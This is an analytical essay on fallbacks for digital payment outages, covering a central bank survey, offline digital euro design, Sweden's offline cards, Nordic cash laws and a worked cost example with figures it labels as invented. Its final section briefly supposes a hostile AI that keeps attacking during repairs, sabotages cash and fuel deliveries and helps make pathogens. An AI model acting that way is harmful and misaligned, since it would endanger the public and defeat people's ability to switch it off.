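Workers who keep a water plant running by hand still have to buy food. In much of the world they would pay by card or phone, and each payment depends on messages between the shop, a payment company and at least one bank. Payments are also useful for judging how much a society should spend on a fallback, because people can count most of the losses in money.

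### The survey of central banks

On 1 December 2026, the central banking think tank OMFIF published a survey of 25 central banks, produced in partnership with Giesecke+Devrient, a German company that makes banknotes and payment technology. According to Tronco's *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (2026), more than 70% thought losing their country's biggest payment provider for a day would seriously threaten financial stability. But 92% reported that people could not pay offline, or could do so only through limited or proprietary systems. IT Finanzmagazin's *Digitales Zentralbankgeld* (2026) reports that in 57% of the markets studied, the three largest providers handle three-quarters of transactions, so a fault at one company can stop a large share of payments.

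The sample is so small that one bank's answer shifts a result by about four percentage points, and the answers are officials' judgments rather than measured losses. Giesecke+Devrient also has a commercial interest in offline payments. OMFIF's *Offline solutions are integral to the future of digital money* mentions that the company and two partners have an agreement with the European Central Bank to supply the offline part of the digital euro, a planned electronic form of cash. That is a reason to be careful with the company's recommendations, but it doesn't account for what the central banks reported about their own countries.

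In February 2026, ransomware at BridgePay, an American payment processor, led some shops and local governments to accept only cash. Cash worked as a fallback there, at least for purchases at a counter. It helps much less with wages, rent and mortgages, which people mostly pay through banks. When the faulty CrowdStrike update hit payroll companies in 2024, some employees were paid late, a problem that shops accepting cash could not solve.

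### Why paying offline is hard

In an ordinary card payment, the shop's terminal contacts the customer's bank to check whether the account has enough money. If the terminal can't connect, the shop has to decide whether to accept the payment without that check.

The main danger of storing digital money on people's own devices is double spending. Suppose a woman's phone holds €100 as a file. She copies the file, then pays a grocer with the original and a pharmacist with the copy. The issuer's digital signature proves that the money was once genuine, but the copy carries the same signature, and neither shop can see the other's sale. Golemanov (2026), in *The offline digital euro*, explains that cryptography alone cannot prevent this when the two parties have no access to a shared record. Designers therefore keep the money in a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that should prevent it from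 being spent twice.

The European Central Bank has taken this approach for the offline digital euro. The payer's chip lowers its balance and the recipient's chip raises its own. The payment is final at once, and the recipient can spend the money again without going online.

Golemanov worries about what happens after someone breaks a chip, as people have done with certified chips before. Forged euros would only be part of a balance, so nothing would distinguish them from real ones. The central bank would eventually notice that people were redeeming more money than it had issued, but it could not tell who had created the excess or which devices to block. Golemanov proposes numbered units, like banknotes, that each carry a signed record of their transfers. If someone copies a unit and spends it at two shops, its history splits into two versions, which the central bank can detect once both shops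 are back online. The shops have handed over their goods by then, so this does not prevent the fraud. The record could also reveal who paid whom, which a banknote does not.

Other systems sold as offline postpone settlement, the step in which money moves between banks. The terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns. Tronco cites a 2024 note in which US Federal Reserve staff said they had found no evidence of any fully offline digital payment system in operation.

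Postponed settlement creates a credit risk. If a customer with €20 in her account buys €60 of groceries during an outage, her bank finds out days later, and someone has to cover the missing €40. Shops have good reason to refuse the card unless the banks, shops and payment companies agree in advance who will cover such losses.

### What Sweden and Norway have done

Sweden dealt with this problem by agreement. Its central bank, the Riksbank, began talks with banks, card networks, payment companies and retailers in autumn 2024, and its *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) describes the outcome. Since 1 July 2026, people have been able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during data outages of up to seven days.

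To pay offline, the customer inserts a physical card and enters the PIN, since contactless payment doesn't work. The chip approves the purchase itself and keeps a running total. It stops approving purchases when the total reaches a limit, which should cover at least a week of a household's essential shopping. The total resets to zero the next time the card is approved online. The card issuer bears the risk on each purchase up to a "floor limit" of at least 2,000 kronor, the Swedish equivalent of a €200 standard in several other countries. Terminals should always try to reach the bank first, so that nobody can avoid a check by paying offline.

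The parties promised only to "strive" for these measures, so the agreement does not create a legal duty. Seven card issuers had joined by the launch, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). The Riksbank is now studying whether Swish, a popular phone payment service, could work offline too.

Swedish law now requires food shops and pharmacies to accept banknotes and coins at staffed checkouts, and banks to give consumers places to deposit cash throughout the country, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. The exemptions are broad. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026), a shop is exempt if it cannot keep its premises safe, or if the cost of handling cash would force it to close. It may also refuse cash in a single sale if it has an acceptable reason.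 The day before the law took effect, Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported on a food shop that was refusing cash.

Norway gives consumers a wider right to pay in cash. Under section 2-1 of its Financial Contracts Act, quoted by the campaign site Cash Matters in *Norway’s bold break from a cashless future*, a business that regularly sells to consumers on its premises generally has to accept cash there if it accepts other forms of payment. *A practical guide to payment preparedness*, from the central bank, Norges Bank, advises people to keep several kinds of card, including a physical one from BankAxept, a network common in Norway. The bank has also recommended expanding BankAxept's backup system. But in June 2026 its deputy governor, Pål Longva, warned that such recommendations improve nothing until somebody carries them out (Norges Bank (2026)).

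These fallbacks fail in different ways. Sweden's offline cards still need electricity and working terminals, so they help when a cable breaks but not when a bad update disables the terminals. Banknotes need no terminal, but many tills run on software, so Norges Bank wants backup tills that can handle cash. Customers also need to have banknotes already, because cash machines depend on networks. OMFIF's *Don't kill cash* (2026) compares cash to an emergency generator, and a generator also needs fuel stored in advance.

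### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer family of methods built on different mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so the statement doesn't show whether any payment system uses the affected algorithms. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that one widely used standard in online finance is intact. The findings are a reason for banks to change to the new standards sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI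 now plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027.

*Does the AI panic mean it's time to stash cash* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how the news made some people think about keeping cash at home. Cash would let them shop during an outage, but it would not protect their savings if criminals could forge bank transfers. If cryptography were broken, offline card payments could be more exposed than online ones, because a terminal with no connection cannot check with the bank that a chip's approval is genuine.

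### An invented example

A simple calculation shows what a payment fallback might be worth. **All the figures in it are invented.** Let p be the yearly chance of a major outage, L the loss it causes without a fallback, and s the share of that loss the fallback saves. The fallback's expected value per year is

V = p × L × s.

Suppose an outage lasts five days and costs €1 billion a day, its yearly chance is 2%, and the fallback saves 30% of the loss:

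- The loss from one outage is 5 × €1 billion = €5 billion.
- The expected loss per year is 0.02 × €5 billion = €100 million.
- The fallback is worth 0.30 × €100 million = €30 million a year.

This is an average. In about 49 years out of 50 the fallback saves nothing, and in the remaining year it saves €1.5 billion.

Now suppose that powerful AI would raise the yearly chance to 10%, by making skilled attacks cheap, and that the government gives it even odds of arriving:

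- The overall chance of an outage is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.
- The expected loss per year is 0.06 × €5 billion = €300 million.
- The fallback is worth 0.30 × €300 million = €90 million a year.

This assumes that the fallback works as well against a much better attacker, which is doubtful. Such an attacker might strike on payday, or disable tills and card networks together. If the fallback saves only 10% of the loss in that case, each possibility needs its own calculation:

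- Without powerful AI, the fallback is worth 0.02 × €5 billion × 0.30 = €30 million.
- With powerful AI, it is worth 0.10 × €5 billion × 0.10 = €50 million.
- At even odds, it is worth 0.5 × €30 million + 0.5 × €50 million = €40 million a year.

So someone who is certain that powerful AI is impossible should still pay up to €30 million a year for this fallback, and someone who expects powerful AI should usually pay more. With these figures, expecting powerful AI is a reason to spend less only if the fallback would save less than 6% of the loss in the powerful AI case, because it would then be worth less than €30 million a year.

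Beliefs about AI also affect what to buy. Another option is a digital security programme that would prevent one outage in five, with or without powerful AI. The table gives each option's yearly value in millions of euros.

| Option | Powerful AI impossible | Even odds | Powerful AI certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback that always saves 30% | 30 | 90 | 150 |
| Fallback that saves only 10% against powerful AI | 30 | 40 | 50 |
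| Security that prevents one outage in five | 20 | 60 | 100 |

If the fallback and the security programme cost the same, a government that thought powerful AI impossible would buy the fallback first. A government that put the odds of powerful AI at 50%, and expected the fallback to work poorly, would buy the security programme first. It might then buy the fallback too, but the security programme would have cut outages by a fifth, reducing the fallback's value from €40 million to €32 million.

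Real governments don't know these numbers. The chance of a major outage is especially uncertain, and any error in that estimate changes the answer proportionally. A very capable attacker might also defeat the security programme. But the calculation still shows what people disagree about. Two officials can hold opposite views on whether machines will ever match human minds and still agree on spending the first €30 million.

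### The case against spending more

Fallbacks cost money every year, whether or not anything fails. Shops have to count, guard and transport cash. When Swedish lawmakers wrote the cost exemption, they accepted that this expense could put some shops out of business. Offline cards need suitable chips and terminals, and issuers take on losses that an online check would have prevented.

Some of those losses would come from fraud. A terminal with no connection cannot check whether a card has been reported stolen, so a thief who knows the PIN could keep buying until the chip reaches its limit. Honest customers could also spend money they don't have. A low limit reduces both kinds of loss, but it makes the card less useful in a long outage, when people need it most.

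The Swedish scheme also excludes people under 18 and adults whose banks won't allow them an overdraft, because their cards have to check the balance online for every payment. Many of those adults are probably short of money already. If a country relied on offline cards alone, these people couldn't pay for things in a crisis, which is a good reason to keep cash as well, even though few people use it.

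Money spent on fallbacks could instead go to digital security. Norges Bank believes that Norway's payment system is secure mainly because its digital systems are secure, and that cash accounts for only a small share of payments. Better security can reduce everyday fraud as well as the risk of disaster, while a fallback is useful only after something has gone wrong.

This argument about proportions is sound and may justify spending most of the money on security, but it is a much weaker case for having no fallback. Banknotes work whatever caused the network to fail, including attacks and errors that the designers of its security measures did not anticipate. Norges Bank itself wants cash to remain available for emergencies. Some preparations cost almost nothing, such as keeping a physical card at home and remembering its PIN.

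### Who supports resilience, and why

People who doubt that machines can match human minds have a reason to want fallbacks. If software is as unreliable as Lanier and Parnas thought, ordinary mistakes will keep causing outages even if no one builds powerful AI. The best fallback for such outages is simple and shares as few parts as possible with the system it replaces, which makes cash a better choice than offline cards.

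The companies building the most capable AI also call for resilience. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (August 2026) reported on an open letter from those two companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others. The letter warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, including on hospitals and water plants. Some of the signatories sell the technology that makes such attacks cheaper, and some also sell protection against them. But European financial authorities, which sell neither, have given similar warnings. The letter emphasised stronger cyber defences, as the invented example would lead one to expect from people who think powerful attackers are coming.

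In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan instead call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They therefore put institutional reform first, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In their view, a government can prepare for disruption without first settling whether superintelligence is coming.

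Sweden's experience supports their emphasis on institutions. The Riksbank chose approval by the card's chip because the method was already proven. Sweden still needed nearly two years of negotiation and preparation before customers could rely on it to buy a week's essentials, because banks, card networks and shops had to agree on limits, liability and terminal settings. Similarly, no central bank in the OMFIF survey named technology as the biggest obstacle to developing digital money.

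These groups can support the same cash law for different reasons, but they would disagree about how to spend a larger budget. Someone worried about ordinary failures would spend it on spare tills and cash deliveries, while someone expecting far more capable attackers would put more into finding and repairing flaws. Kapoor and colleagues' argument supports the agreements and public bodies that make either kind of spending effective.

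### An AI hostile to humanity

Manual backups are weak protection against a powerful AI that is trying to destroy or disempower humanity. A fallback gets people through a limited period while they repair the normal system. Asahi's staff could sell beer using paper orders for two months because their attacker was not also trying to stop those orders. A hostile AI would have good reason to keep attacking during the repairs, and to attack the fallback too. It could study published emergency plans and interfere with deliveries of cash or fuel. The fallback would then almost certainly fail when the main system did, however independent the two looked beforehand.

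Such an AI could also do harm without causing outages. It might help create a dangerous pathogen or gain control of weapons, and holding cash wouldn't protect people from either. The loss would also be permanent, so the formula for a five-day outage, which assumes everyone goes back to work afterward, wouldn't apply.

Fallbacks could still help at an earlier stage. As with a utility's AI, people will find it easier to switch off an AI that runs a payment network if shops can take cash in the meantime. But they have to notice the danger in time and still be able to turn the system off, and cash doesn't help with either. Someone whose main fear is a hostile AI should therefore put far more effort into preventing anyone from building one, making AI systems' goals safe and monitoring what those systems do than into fallbacks.
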